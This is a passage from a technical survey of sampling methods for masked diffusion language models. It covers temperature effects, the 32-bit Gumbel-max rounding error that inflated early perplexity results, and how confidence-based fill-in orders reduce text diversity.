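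$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{output}) = B + C(\lambda) - R(\lambda)$$

$B$ (lost dependence) is the same at every temperature. $C$ (prediction error) is zero for a perfect denoiser at temperature 1 and grows as the temperature moves away from 1. $R$ (the credit for mixing fill-in orders) also depends on the temperature. Training and held-out loss measure predictions, so they include $B$ and $C$ but not $R$. The temperature that gives the best predictions may therefore not give the best texts.

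For example, a text might consist of two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that agree 70 per cent of the time. When both bits are masked, a perfect denoiser gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each. Once one bit is visible, the denoiser gives the other a 70 per cent chance of matching it.

With two equal steps, the sampler draws both bits in the same step in half of all runs. Bits drawn together are independent, so they agree half the time. In the other runs, the sampler draws one bit after the other, and they agree 70 per cent of the time. Overall, the bits agree 60 per cent of the time, so the output is too random.

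A lower temperature leaves the 50:50 predictions alone but sharpens the 70:30 ones. If the runs that draw the bits in turn agreed 90 per cent of the time, the average would be $(50+90)/2 = 70$ per cent, exactly right. Turning 70:30 into 90:10 takes an inverse temperature of

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(0.9/0.1)}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 2.59$$

or a temperature of about 0.39. The terms of the equation, in bits, change as follows.

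| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| $B$, lost dependence | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| $C$, prediction error | 0 | 0.111 |
| $R$, credit for mixing orders | 0.028 | 0.170 |
| Total error, $B + C - R$ | 0.031 | 0 |

The predictions get worse, although the texts become perfect. $R$ measures how much can be inferred from a finished text about the order in which it was generated, and sharpening makes the two kinds of run easier to tell apart. At temperature 1, five in eight mismatched pairs come from runs that drew the bits together, compared with five in six at temperature 0.39.

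A less accurate denoiser can also generate better samples. A network that wrongly gave a visible bit's partner a 90 per cent chance of matching would have a higher loss on real data than the perfect denoiser, but its two-step output at temperature 1 would be exactly right.

The correction shrinks as the sampler takes more steps, because the bits share a step less often.

| Equal steps | Agreement at temperature 1 | Temperature that restores 70% |
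|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 68% | 0.89 |
| 100 | 69.8% | 0.99 |

Some losses are too large for any temperature to repair. If the bits should agree 80 per cent of the time and the sampler takes two steps, greedy decoding of the second bit gives at most $(50+100)/2 = 75$ per cent agreement. Temperature has no effect in the "New York" and "Los Angeles" example from the previous section, because the denoiser there gives either 50:50 or complete certainty, and sharpening changes neither.

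Amin and colleagues generalise the two-bit result in a theorem. It covers samplers that take at least two steps and choose positions at random, and data in which every combination of tokens has some chance of occurring. For almost all such data distributions (all but a set of zero volume), temperature 1 is not the best setting for a perfect denoiser.

The proof uses the slope of the error with respect to temperature, measured at temperature 1. If the slope isn't zero, a small change in temperature in one direction must reduce the error. The slope is an analytic function of the data probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. A distribution built like the two-bit example has a nonzero slope, so the slope is zero only on a set of zero volume.

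The theorem doesn't determine whether the temperature should go up or down. The same paper reports the best temperature for 280 random distributions over texts of two or three tokens, and it was below 1 in 279 of them. The median best inverse temperature was 1.16, a temperature of about 0.86, and the median reduction in error was 5.6 per cent. These gains are modest, and results on such short texts give no estimate for real language.

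Lowering the temperature can also make the text worse, as the A and B example shows. If the sampler draws both tokens in one step at temperature 1, 48 per cent of the texts combine the start of one text with the ending of another. At temperature 0.5, 62 per cent do. With greedy decoding, all of them do, because A is the most likely first token and B's ending is the most likely ending.

### The temperature sweep on MDLM

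To test the effect on real text, Amin and colleagues took the published checkpoint of MDLM, Sahoo and colleagues' masked model, and changed only its sampler. For each setting, they generated 128 texts of 1,024 tokens without a prompt and measured generative perplexity with GPT-2. The standard sampler uses temperature 1 and 64-bit random numbers, which avoid a rounding error that acts like a lower temperature. The table shows results at different temperatures, all with 64-bit numbers, and gives token entropy in brackets.

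| Steps | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 357.6 (5.79) | 109.8 (5.37) |
| 64 | 154.9 (5.71) | 53.1 (5.36) |
| 256 | 115.5 (5.66) | 40.9 (5.31) |
| 1,024 | 107.1 (5.63) | 36.6 (5.26) |

At 64 steps, temperature 0.9 gives a perplexity of 53, half that of the standard sampler at 1,024 steps. Token entropy is 5.36 nats, equivalent to text spread evenly over about 213 different tokens, compared with 5.63 nats, or about 279 tokens, for the standard sampler. The sample of web text that Franca and Tong measured lies between them, at 5.48 nats or about 240 tokens, so the standard sampler's texts are a little more varied in vocabulary than human writing and those sampled at 0.9 a little less.

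Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 made the model's predictions worse. It raised the loss on 512 held-out web texts by 0.036 to 0.068 nats per token, across all three checkpoints and all five step counts tested. The best temperature for prediction was 1 or 1.05, so the network isn't underconfident, and the lower perplexity doesn't come from correcting its probabilities.

The mechanism in the two-bit example doesn't explain the whole improvement. In that example, sharpening is almost unnecessary by 100 steps. In MDLM, temperature 0.9 cuts perplexity by a factor of about 3 at 16 steps and still by a factor of 2.9 at 1,024 steps, when only about one pair of tokens in a thousand shares a step. The most obvious other cause is the scorer, since sharpening makes any text more predictable to GPT-2. By the paper's own account, its theory doesn't show how much of the gain comes from parallel sampling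 and how much from the preferences of the scoring model.

AI judges also gave higher quality ratings to texts from a version of this sampler that combined temperature 0.9 with 32-bit numbers, so the improvement isn't limited to perplexity.

Small changes in temperature have a large effect both above and below 1. The next table shows results for a model the authors trained themselves with the MDLM recipe, again sampled with 64 steps and 64-bit numbers.

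| Temperature | Generative perplexity | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 23.1 | 4.88 |
| 0.85 | 34.4 | 5.13 |
| 0.90 | 52.3 | 5.34 |
| 0.95 | 84.0 | 5.51 |
| 1.00 | 144.0 | 5.69 |
| 1.05 | 266.8 | 5.86 |
| 1.10 | 573.7 | 6.04 |

Each 0.05 reduction in temperature divides the perplexity by between 1.5 and 2.2. Token entropy is closest to the human figure at a temperature of 0.95, but the perplexity there is 84, about five times as high as for human text. No single temperature matches human writing on both measures. Amin and colleagues treated an entropy below 5 nats as a warning of repetitive text. They chose 0.9 because it was the lowest temperature in their sweep that kept entropy above that threshold at most step counts with 32-bit numbers. Their choice is reasonable, but a different threshold would have led to a different temperature.

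Temperature can also reverse a comparison between two models. The paper compares its model after 20,800 training steps with the same model after 915,000. At temperature 1 with four sampling steps, the longer-trained version had a generative perplexity 1.4 times as high, although its held-out loss was lower. The reversal disappeared at temperature 0.8, and with 64 or more sampling steps the longer-trained version was better at every setting compared. At four steps and temperature 1, both versions had perplexities above 1,000, which means neither was producing usable text, so the reversal matters mainly as a warning about comparing few-step samplers at a fixed temperature.

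### Other controls that act like temperature

Samplers for large masked models such as LLaDA usually add random noise to the scores instead of computing the tempered probabilities. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, write the rule as follows. For each token $v$ with score $\ell_v$, the sampler draws a random number $U_v$ between 0 and 1 and computes

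$$S_v = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{(-\ln U_v)^{T}}$$

The sampler then takes the token with the largest $S_v$. Taking logarithms shows that this is the token with the largest $\ell_v + T g_v$, where $g_v = -\ln(-\ln U_v)$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution.

If the noise for "dawn", "noon" and "breakfast" is 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, the totals at $T = 1$ are 2.2, 2.5 and −0.3, so the sampler picks "noon". At $T = 0.5$ they are 2.1, 1.75 and −0.15, so it picks "dawn". At $T = 0$ the noise has no effect and the procedure is greedy. With exact arithmetic, this method draws every token with the same probability as the ordinary temperature formula, so the Gumbel-noise temperature is equivalent to the token temperature. Token temperature affects only the choice of token, while a separate position temperature can randomise which blanks the sampler fills next.

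Nucleus sampling excludes unlikely tokens by drawing, at each position, only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, often 90 per cent. Lemercier, Geffner and colleagues (2026), in *DiLaDiff*, found that MDLM needed nucleus sampling to produce reasonable text at temperatures close to 1, and that MDLM's token entropy fell quickly as the temperature went down.

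Their own model, LaDiff, kept more of its variety when the temperature was lowered. It first uses continuous diffusion to draw a set of vectors that summarise the whole text, then a masked model writes the text with those vectors as an extra input. At 1,024 decoding steps, lowering the masked model's temperature to 0.7 reduced generative perplexity from 62.9 to 47.8, while token entropy fell only from 5.40 to 5.26 nats.

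This is because LaDiff makes many of its random choices before it writes any tokens, and the token temperature doesn't affect those choices. In plain MDLM, every random choice is a choice of position or token, so a lower temperature narrows all the choices of wording and content. In the sweep above, MDLM lost 0.37 nats at 1,024 steps from a much smaller temperature change than in the LaDiff experiment, from 1 to 0.9, although the two experiments used different vocabularies and LaDiff's sampler also used nucleus sampling.

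Continuous diffusion models, which work on noisy vectors instead of tokens, have a further control called the score temperature. At each step the sampler uses the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability and points toward more probable vectors. This score is unrelated to the token scores in the softmax formula. The score temperature divides it by $T$.

The score temperature avoids the obstacle that makes whole-text sharpening so hard elsewhere:

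$$\nabla \ln \frac{p(z)^{1/T}}{Z_T} = \frac{1}{T}\,\nabla \ln p(z)$$

Here $z$ is the noisy vectors of the whole text. $Z_T$ doesn't depend on $z$, so it drops out of the gradient. Dividing the score by $T < 1$ therefore sharpens the distribution of the whole noisy text without requiring a sum over all possible texts. This isn't exactly whole-text temperature, because sharpening noisy data differs from sharpening clean data and then adding noise. For example, if normally distributed data and the added noise both have variance 1, sharpening at $T = 0.5$ gives a variance of 1 when applied after the noise is added and 1.5 when applied before.

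Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, compared the score temperature with ordinary token temperature in RePlaid, a continuous model with about 0.1 billion parameters. They trained it on school maths problems with solutions in Python and tested it on GSM8K. Only the score temperature worked, and with it RePlaid solved 42.5 per cent of the problems, against 40.3 per cent for the best discrete diffusion model in the comparison. The comparison leaves out models that use self-conditioning, which gives each step the previous step's guess at the finished text as an extra input.

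Self-conditioning is itself a form of sharpening, because each guess makes the next one more confident and the effect builds up over the steps. In Yang and colleagues' tests on web text, without any temperature setting, the self-conditioned RePlaid reached a generative perplexity of about 21 at 1,024 steps. Its token entropy at high step counts was the lowest of all the models they compared. Its score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones, got worse at 512 and 1,024 steps. For such a model, adding steps reduces variety, much as lowering the temperature does.

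Guidance sharpens a text towards its prompt. The network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. For a choice among tokens, with a guidance strength $w$, the probability of token $v$ becomes proportional to

$$p(v \mid \text{prompt})^{w}\; p(v)^{1-w}$$

With $w = 1$, guidance gives the ordinary prediction. Suppose that "dawn" and "noon" are equally likely given the prompt, but that without it "dawn" has a probability of 20 per cent and "noon" 80 per cent. Temperature has no effect here, because equal probabilities stay equal at any setting. Guidance with $w = 2$ gives "dawn" $0.5^2/0.2 = 1.25$ and "noon" $0.5^2/0.8 \approx 0.31$, which normalise to 80 per cent and 20 per cent. Guidance favours the word that the prompt makes more likely, whereas lowering the temperature favours the word that is already more likely.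 Continuous models apply the same idea to the score, adding $w$ times the difference between the scores with and without the prompt to the score without it. Guidance usually requires two predictions per step, so it can double the computation.

### Where lowering the temperature stops helping

The gains from a temperature of 0.9 were found in small models writing web text without a prompt. Larger masked models that answer questions usually use greedy decoding (temperature 0), the default in the official code for LLaDA and Dream. To test whether any higher temperature would do better, Amin and colleagues ran LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-7B on 256 problems from GSM8K and all 164 HumanEval problems, at temperatures from 0 to 2, with three random seeds for each temperature above 0.

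Greedy decoding was best for both LLaDA and Dream on GSM8K, where LLaDA solved 80.9 per cent of the problems and Dream 75.4 per cent. It was also best for Dream on HumanEval. LLaDA's HumanEval results varied little between temperatures of 0 and 1 compared with the uncertainty between seeds. Both models failed at high enough temperatures, as did autoregressive models in the same tests.

The theorem concerns how well a sampler reproduces a whole distribution of texts, so these results don't contradict it. A maths problem has one correct answer, and a sampler that always gives it scores higher than one that reproduces every answer people might write. Greedy decoding is equivalent to a token temperature of zero, the lowest possible, so further improvements have to come from elsewhere, such as a better choice of which positions to fill first. It also makes the choice of tokens deterministic, so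 repeated attempts at a problem are identical unless something else in the sampler varies.

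## The rounding error that made diffusion text look better

The first masked diffusion models to rival GPT-2 seemed to produce better text than autoregressive models of the same size. Their samplers used 32-bit random numbers, and rounding in those numbers made rare tokens appear too seldom. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues traced the apparent advantage to this error.

### The early claims

Lou and colleagues trained SEDD at the sizes of GPT-2 Small and Medium and generated 1,024-token texts from both kinds of model without a prompt. SEDD matched GPT-2's generative perplexity with 32 times fewer network evaluations. With 2,048 steps, its perplexity was six to eight times lower than GPT-2's. Lou and colleagues knew that a lower temperature can "hack" this score, so they sampled both models without temperature scaling, and they considered SEDD's ability to write well without it a strength.

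Results from the 2024 models MDLM and MD4 seemed to confirm that masked diffusion beats autoregressive models on generative perplexity if it gets enough sampling steps. Shi and colleagues, who built MD4, were wary of the measure because a loss of diversity can lower it, and they moved those results to an appendix.

Two early results suggested a problem. Sahoo and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out human text, which involves no sampling. They reported 17.54 for an autoregressive model and an upper bound of 23.21 for MDLM, trained on the same amount of text (lower is better). *Promises, Outlooks and Challenges of Diffusion Language Modeling* (2024) found that SEDD's texts became more repetitive, and their token entropy fell, as the number of sampling steps rose. More steps should bring a sampler closer to the distribution the model has learned, so they should not steadily reduce variety.

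### The Gumbel-max trick and its cap

These samplers drew tokens with the Gumbel noise method from the previous section, which is known as the Gumbel-max trick. At temperature 1, the method picks the option with the smallest value of

$$w_i = \frac{-\ln u_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the option's probability and $u_i$ is its random number between 0 and 1.

One can think of $w_i$ as the time, in minutes, at which alarm clock $i$ rings. The clock rings at random, at an average rate of $\pi_i$ per minute, and the option whose clock rings first wins. Each clock's chance of ringing first is its share of the total rate. The rates add up to one, so option $i$ wins with probability $\pi_i$.

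The trick is slightly inaccurate on a computer because $u_i$ has limited precision. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is $1-2^{-24}$, or about 0.99999994, so the noise, $-\ln(-\ln u_i)$, can't exceed about 16.6. With 64-bit numbers the cap is about 36.7. If $M$ is the cap, clock $i$ can't ring before $e^{-M}/\pi_i$ minutes. In 32-bit arithmetic $e^{-M}$ is about 0.00000006. For an option with a 1 per cent chance, the earliest possible ring is less than a thousandth of a second after the start. For an option with a one-in-a-billion chance it is 60 minutes, and by then another clock has almost certainly rung.

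A much lower cap makes the effect visible. In the ferry example, "dawn", "noon" and "breakfast" have probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. A cap of 2.3 makes their clocks start about 0.15, 0.41 and 1.11 minutes late, which changes the probabilities to 74, 22 and 4 per cent. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 instead gives 73, 21 and 6 per cent. Both changes favour the most likely word, but the cap lowers the probability of the least likely word more.

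Zheng and colleagues derive the exact effect. For $K$ options sorted from least to most likely, the cap changes the probability of option $n$ to

$$\pi'_n = \pi_n \sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta(i), \qquad \beta(i) = \frac{e^{\left(K+1-i-S_i/\pi_i\right)e^{-M}} - e^{\left(K+1-i-S_i/\pi_{i-1}\right)e^{-M}}}{S_i}$$

where $S_i$ is the sum of the probabilities from option $i$ upwards, and the second exponential is zero when $i = 1$. No $\beta(i)$ is negative, so a likelier option never gets a smaller multiplier than a less likely one.

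### Why more steps made it worse

A cap of 16.6 should hardly matter on its own. It mainly affects tokens with probabilities below about 0.00000006, and even if all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary were that unlikely, their combined probability would be only 0.3 per cent.

The original masked samplers, however, used a single draw to decide both whether to fill a position and which token to put there. The mask was one of the options, and with many steps it took nearly all the probability. In the first of $N$ equal steps, a token that the denoiser gives probability $p$ has only a $p/N$ chance in the draw. For an option this rare, the formula reduces to roughly

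$$\pi' \approx \pi\, e^{-e^{-M}/\pi}$$

with $\pi = p/N$. Multiplying the number of steps by ten therefore makes the delay ten times as long. The table applies this approximation to the first step and shows how often 32-bit sampling draws a token, as a percentage of how often it should.

| Steps | Token with $p$ = 1% | Token with $p$ = 0.1% | Token with $p$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94 |
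| 1,000 | 99.4 | 94 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 94 | 55 | 0.3 |
| 50,000 | 74 | 5 | 0 |

With 64-bit numbers, every entry would be 100 to within a tiny fraction of a per cent.

The cap also makes the order in which the sampler fills positions depend on the denoiser's predictions, although in theory the order is random. Suppose the denoiser is certain about one position and spreads its prediction for another evenly over 2,000 tokens. In the first of 10,000 steps, 32-bit sampling fills the certain position almost as often as it should, but the uncertain one at only 30 per cent of the correct rate. Most of the missing draws go to the mask instead, so the uncertain position stays blank while the sampler fills easier ones. Later steps have a higher chance of filling each remaining mask, so the cap matters less towards the end, but by then the easy words have narrowed the choices for the rest.

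Zheng and colleagues consider this second effect the main cause of the lost variety and argue that it accumulates over the steps. Their evidence is that their first-hitting sampler, which fills one randomly chosen position at a time, loses little diversity with 32-bit numbers. But that sampler also leaves the mask out of the draw, so token probabilities are no longer divided by the number of steps. Because the comparison removes both effects at once, it can't show which one matters more.

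Autoregressive models also avoid this problem because they never draw a mask token or choose which position to fill. PyTorch, the software library that models such as Llama use, relies on the Gumbel-max trick in its standard sampling function, but Zheng and colleagues saw no notable harm from it at 32-bit precision.

### The tests

Zheng and colleagues first ran the original 32-bit code for SEDD, MDLM and an autoregressive model, using between 100 and 10,000 steps for the diffusion models. The masked models overtook the autoregressive model in generative perplexity at about 2,000 steps. Their token entropy was lower than the autoregressive model's at every step count and kept falling as the number of steps increased.

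Near 50,000 steps, their perplexity dropped below 15, lower than the 17.1 that Franca and Tong measured for human web text. The "lane lane lane" passage quoted earlier is a SEDD sample at 50,000 steps. A similar MDLM sample is a baseball story whose speakers keep repeating "I bet".

To find the cause, the researchers changed only the code that draws tokens. They generated eight texts with 2,048 steps for each of three versions. One version used 64-bit numbers but rescaled them to impose the 32-bit cap.

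| Version | Generative perplexity | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31.2 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126.1 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit cap | 28.6 | 5.12 |

Eight texts are too few to draw conclusions from the small difference between the first and last rows. But both rows differ fourfold from the middle one, and imposing the cap alone brings back the low perplexity. This is strong evidence that the cap causes the low perplexity.

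They then repeated the main comparison in 64-bit precision with 64 texts per setting. The three models each had about 170 million parameters, shared the same architecture except for the autoregressive model's last layer, and had trained on similar amounts of the same web text. All three now had token entropy between 5.60 and 5.70, but the masked models' perplexity was about 100, while the autoregressive model's was below 40.

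With 64-bit numbers and temperatures deliberately set between 0.8 and 1.0, the masked models gave a slightly better trade-off between perplexity and entropy than with the old 32-bit samplers, but they still lagged well behind the autoregressive model. According to the team's summary, published by NVIDIA, they also lowered the autoregressive model's temperature to compare the models at equal entropy and got the same result.

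### What the correction settled

The correction refutes the claim that masked diffusion models of this size write better web text than matched autoregressive models, at least as measured by generative perplexity. It also undermines the claim that SEDD needed no sharpening, because rounding in its sampler was sharpening the text unnoticed. The held-out scores, which this rounding can't affect, had already supported the same conclusion.

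Some of the early results have not been retested. Zheng and colleagues reran SEDD and MDLM but not MD4, which used a different software library, JAX. Shi and colleagues had noted that JAX's sampling function also cuts off small probabilities, but nobody in this exchange measured how much that helped MD4. The corrected tests also covered only text generated without a prompt, so they did not check Lou and colleagues' report that SEDD beat GPT-2 at continuing a prompt. In that comparison, SEDD scored 0.957 on MAUVE, which measures closeness to human text, against 0.955 for GPT-2 with nucleus sampling and 0.802 without it.

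The comparison may also favour autoregressive models. Zheng and colleagues concede that text naturally runs from left to right, which suits these models better. The scoring model, GPT-2 Large, is also autoregressive, which could add to their advantage. Neither point would restore the original claim, because that claim relied on the same kind of scorer.

Zheng and colleagues went further and urged researchers to reconsider investing in masked diffusion, partly because each network run takes more computation in a masked model. Their experiments provide little evidence about larger models that answer questions, or about samplers that choose their positions more carefully.

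Later code made 64-bit sampling the default. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) avoids generative perplexity altogether, partly because a biased sampler can lower it unintentionally.

### Using 32-bit numbers on purpose

Amin and colleagues argue that the undeclared distortion from 32-bit sampling can become a useful setting once researchers choose it openly. They call it "a distinct sharpening, not a relabeled temperature", because it changes when tokens appear as well as which ones appear.

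The table shows the difference in their results for the public MDLM model, which come from the same experiments as the temperature sweep in the previous section. The second column gives perplexity with 32-bit numbers at temperature 1, and token entropy in brackets. The last two columns compare each change separately with 64-bit sampling at temperature 1.

| Steps | 32-bit, temperature 1 | Perplexity reduction from 32-bit numbers | Perplexity reduction from temperature 0.9 |
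|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 338.7 (5.78) | 1.1 times | 3.3 times |
| 64 | 107.6 (5.62) | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| 256 | 61.5 (5.45) | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |
| 1,024 | 42.5 (5.33) | 2.5 times | 2.9 times |

The effect of using 32-bit numbers is negligible at 16 steps and grows steadily with the number of steps, as expected from the calculation above, while the effect of lowering the temperature hardly changes. The rounding error therefore inflated early results at 2,048 steps far more than results at a few dozen steps.

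The case for using 32-bit numbers instead of lowering the temperature is weak. With 32-bit numbers, 1,024 steps give a perplexity of 42.5 and an entropy of 5.33 nats, while temperature 0.9 with 64-bit numbers reaches 40.9 and 5.31 nats in 256 steps. The two effects add up, though, and combining them gives 41.3 and 5.27 nats at 64 steps and 21.8 and 5.01 nats at 1,024.

All five AI judges rated texts from the combined setting higher in quality than texts from the standard sampler at each of the four step counts in the table. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, they also rated the texts as more varied in content, even though token entropy was lower. The judges compared texts generated with both changes against texts generated with neither, so the results don't isolate the effect of the 32-bit numbers. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their automated judging still needs fuller checks against human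 readers.

The combined setting also uses 40 per cent less peak memory and runs 17 per cent faster than the standard sampler at 1,024 steps. Amin and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and precision for both the new method and the baseline, and reporting which sampler produced each result.

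## How the order of filling in words affects the text

Ancestral sampling fills masked positions in random order. Large masked models such as LLaDA and Dream instead start with the words they predict most confidently, a practice that *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes as common. Two popular rules make the text less varied because they draw the tokens before choosing which positions to fill. In theory, a perfect denoiser that fills one position at a time should be able to work in any order without harming the text.

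### Four rules for choosing positions

Each step begins with one run of the denoiser. Large models usually apply their rule within one block of text at a time, often 32 tokens long. In the rules below, $K$ is the number of positions a step fills.

Random order:

1. Pick $K$ masked positions at random.
2. Draw a token for each of them.

Low-confidence remasking, which LLaDA took over from the 2022 image generator MaskGIT:

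1. Draw a token for every masked position.
2. Look up the probability that the denoiser gave to each drawn token. This is the token's confidence.
3. Keep the $K$ tokens with the highest confidence and mask the rest again.

The confidence threshold, as in a sampler called Fast-dLLM:

1. Draw a token for every masked position and look up its confidence.
2. Keep every token whose confidence is above a threshold, such as 0.9.
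3. If no token passes, keep the most confident one.

Lowest prediction entropy:

1. Compute the entropy of the denoiser's probabilities at each masked position.
2. Pick the $K$ positions with the lowest entropy.
3. Draw a token for each of them.

Dream uses the entropy rule. *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Hersche, Moor-Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives its $K$ as roughly the length of the text divided by the number of steps. The threshold rule has no fixed $K$, so it fills in predictable passages quickly and uncertain ones slowly.

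Starting with predictable words lets a sampler fill in several at once with almost no loss, because the total correlation lost when tokens share a step can't exceed the sum of their entropies. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) uses an entropy limit to decide how many positions to fill at once, and reports speed-ups of two to three times on maths, code and reasoning tests with no loss of performance. *Confidence-Based Decoding is Provably Efficient for Diffusion Language Models under Random Ordering* (2026) proves guarantees for a variant that goes through the masked positions in random order and stops once their total entropy exceeds a set limit. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026) instead trains a small extra network to choose positions, which outperformed the usual rules on logic tasks that are sensitive to order.

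### Text from twenty published models

In *Differences in Text Generated by Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how these choices change the text. They began with ten diffusion models, including LLaDA, Dream and SDAR, and ten autoregressive models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. All had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and ran with their default settings. Each model wrote continuations of up to 512 tokens for 1,000 passages of web text, given the first 30 tokens of each.

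The comparison used three kinds of measure. N-gram entropy is the entropy of the distribution of runs of $n$ consecutive tokens, pooled over all of a model's texts. Semantic coherence is the average similarity between neighbouring sentences, and semantic diversity is one minus the average similarity between whole texts. For both, an embedding model turns the sentences or texts into vectors, and two vectors have a similarity of 1 if they point the same way.

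| Average over ten models | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of single tokens | 7.32 | 6.79 |
| Entropy of token pairs | 11.09 | 10.13 |
| Entropy of token triples | 12.50 | 11.46 |
| Semantic coherence | 0.604 | 0.649 |
| Semantic diversity | 0.589 | 0.597 |

On all three entropy measures, every diffusion model scored below every autoregressive model. The difference in semantic diversity is tiny, and the two groups' scores overlap. The groups differ more in coherence, but a higher coherence score is not always better, since a text that repeats one sentence would score a perfect 1.

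Zhang and colleagues removed texts that were extremely short or very repetitive, which left 9,902 of the 10,000 autoregressive texts but only 7,451 of the diffusion texts. Only 215 of Dream's 1,000 remained. A small sample limits the maximum possible entropy. If the figures are in nats, as their size suggests, 215 texts of 512 tokens can't have a triple entropy above about 11.6, and every autoregressive model scored above 12. Dream's last place (9.91) is therefore partly an artefact of its small sample. Even without Dream, the diffusion average is only 11.63, so the gap between the groups remains.

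Default settings also complicate the comparison because LLaDA and Dream use greedy decoding, which reduces variety regardless of the order in which they fill in words. Zhang and colleagues trained their own models to separate the possible causes.

### Eight models between the two kinds

Masked diffusion training differs from autoregressive training in four ways. The input contains masks, the loss counts only the masked positions, the loss has a weight that depends on the masking rate, and the network can use words on both sides of a mask.

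Zhang and colleagues trained models on the two standard objectives and on six mixtures of them. They left out mixtures that gave the network access to both sides of an intact text, because it could then copy the answer. They trained each 120-million-parameter model on 2 billion tokens of web text and repeated every run with three random seeds.

All eight models then generated text left to right, one token at a time, at temperature 1. Each produced 512 texts of 512 tokens from 32-token prompts. The team compared the models at points in training where they predicted the next token equally well, so differences in the texts could not come from one model being better at this.

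The eight models did not differ significantly in entropy. They fell into two groups on coherence and diversity, and the models trained with context on both sides scored higher on both measures. The masks and the weighting made much less difference. The same split appeared with a different architecture and with TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories.

In this test, no model had any words to the right of the token it was generating, so the higher coherence and diversity must come from what the network learned in two-sided training. The lower entropy of the published diffusion models needs another explanation, and the sampler is the obvious candidate.

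### Only the confidence-based rules lowered entropy

The team next kept the networks trained on the diffusion objective and changed only the fill-in rule. They tested all four rules with blocks of 2, 8 and 32 tokens, aiming for one token per step. Low-confidence remasking and the confidence threshold of 0.9 consistently lowered n-gram entropy compared with left-to-right writing. Random order and the lowest-entropy rule had only minor effects.

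N-gram entropy covers only short runs of tokens, and the entropy of whole texts is infeasible to compute for these samplers. Zhang and colleagues bounded it instead. If $p_{\text{con}}$ is the distribution of texts under a confidence-based rule and $p_{\text{seq}}$ is the distribution under left-to-right writing, then

$$H(p_{\text{con}}) \;\le\; H(p_{\text{con}}, p_{\text{seq}}) \;\le\; H(p_{\text{seq}}) - \delta$$

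for some clearly positive $\delta$. The middle term is the average surprise of the confidence-based texts under the left-to-right sampler, which is easy to compute. The first inequality always holds. The second is an experimental result, and the measured values fell far below the left-to-right entropy. Together they show that the confidence-based rules lower the entropy of whole texts, at least in these small models. The second inequality failed for the other two rules, which by itself doesn't show whether their entropy rose or fell.

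### Why likely words survive more often

The lowest-entropy rule also starts with predictable positions, yet it didn't reduce variety. The difference lies in when the sampler draws the token.

Suppose the first gap in "The □ ferry left □" is "morning" or "evening" with equal probability, the second is "late" with 90 per cent probability and "early" with 10 per cent, and the two gaps are independent. The lowest-entropy rule always fills the second gap first, but it draws the word from these probabilities, so "early" still appears in 10 per cent of sentences, as it should.

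Low-confidence remasking draws a word for each gap and keeps the one with the higher confidence. If it draws "late" for the second gap, that word has a confidence of 0.9 and stays. If it draws "early", the confidence is only 0.1, so the sampler keeps the word in the first gap, which has a confidence of 0.5, and masks the second gap again. In the next step "early" has another 10 per cent chance. It has to be drawn twice in a row to stay, which happens in only 1 per cent of sentences. The entropy of the sentence falls from 1.47 to 1.08 bits, although every prediction was perfect.

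Low-confidence remasking can favour likelier words more strongly in longer blocks, because each step has more sampled words to choose from. If a block has ten independent gaps, each with a 70 per cent word and a 30 per cent word, keeping one token per step fills an average of 96 per cent of the gaps with the likelier word.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that every token in the data is independent of all the others and that the denoiser is perfect. Then neither confidence-based rule can produce texts with a higher entropy than the data. The main step concerns a position that the sampler fills alone. A token $c$ with probability $q_c$ survives only if no other draw in the block beats it, so its chance of appearing there is proportional to

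$$q_c \prod_{j}\Pr\left(\text{the draw at } j \text{ has probability at most } \min(\tau, q_c)\right)$$

where $j$ runs over the other masked positions in the block and $\tau$ is the threshold, which equals 1 for plain low-confidence remasking. The product is never smaller for a likelier token, so it shifts probability towards the likely tokens. If several tokens pass the threshold in the same step, only tokens with a probability above $\tau$ can appear, and the shift goes in the same direction. The entropy at each position therefore can't rise, and the chain rule extends this to the whole text.

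The proof assumes that tokens are independent, which is false for any language. But the assumption helps show that the effect comes from the sampler drawing tokens before it chooses which positions to fill. If it chose the positions first, neither the order nor the number of tokens per step would matter for independent tokens. The proof doesn't rule out that dependence between words offsets the effect in real text.

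In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the confidence-based rules to choose positions as usual, then discarded the tokens there and drew new ones from the same probabilities. N-gram entropy returned to about the level of left-to-right generation. The result held across seeds, two architectures and both collections of text. With greedy decoding, redrawing would change nothing because it would always produce the same token.

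The effects on meaning were less consistent. Confidence-based rules raised coherence in every experiment, but they raised semantic diversity on web text and lowered it on TinyStories. These results therefore don't support a general claim that such rules make texts more or less diverse in meaning. Redrawing the tokens removed the effects on coherence and diversity too, so they also seem to come from the link between the drawn token and the chosen position.

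### The temperature hidden in confidence-based selection

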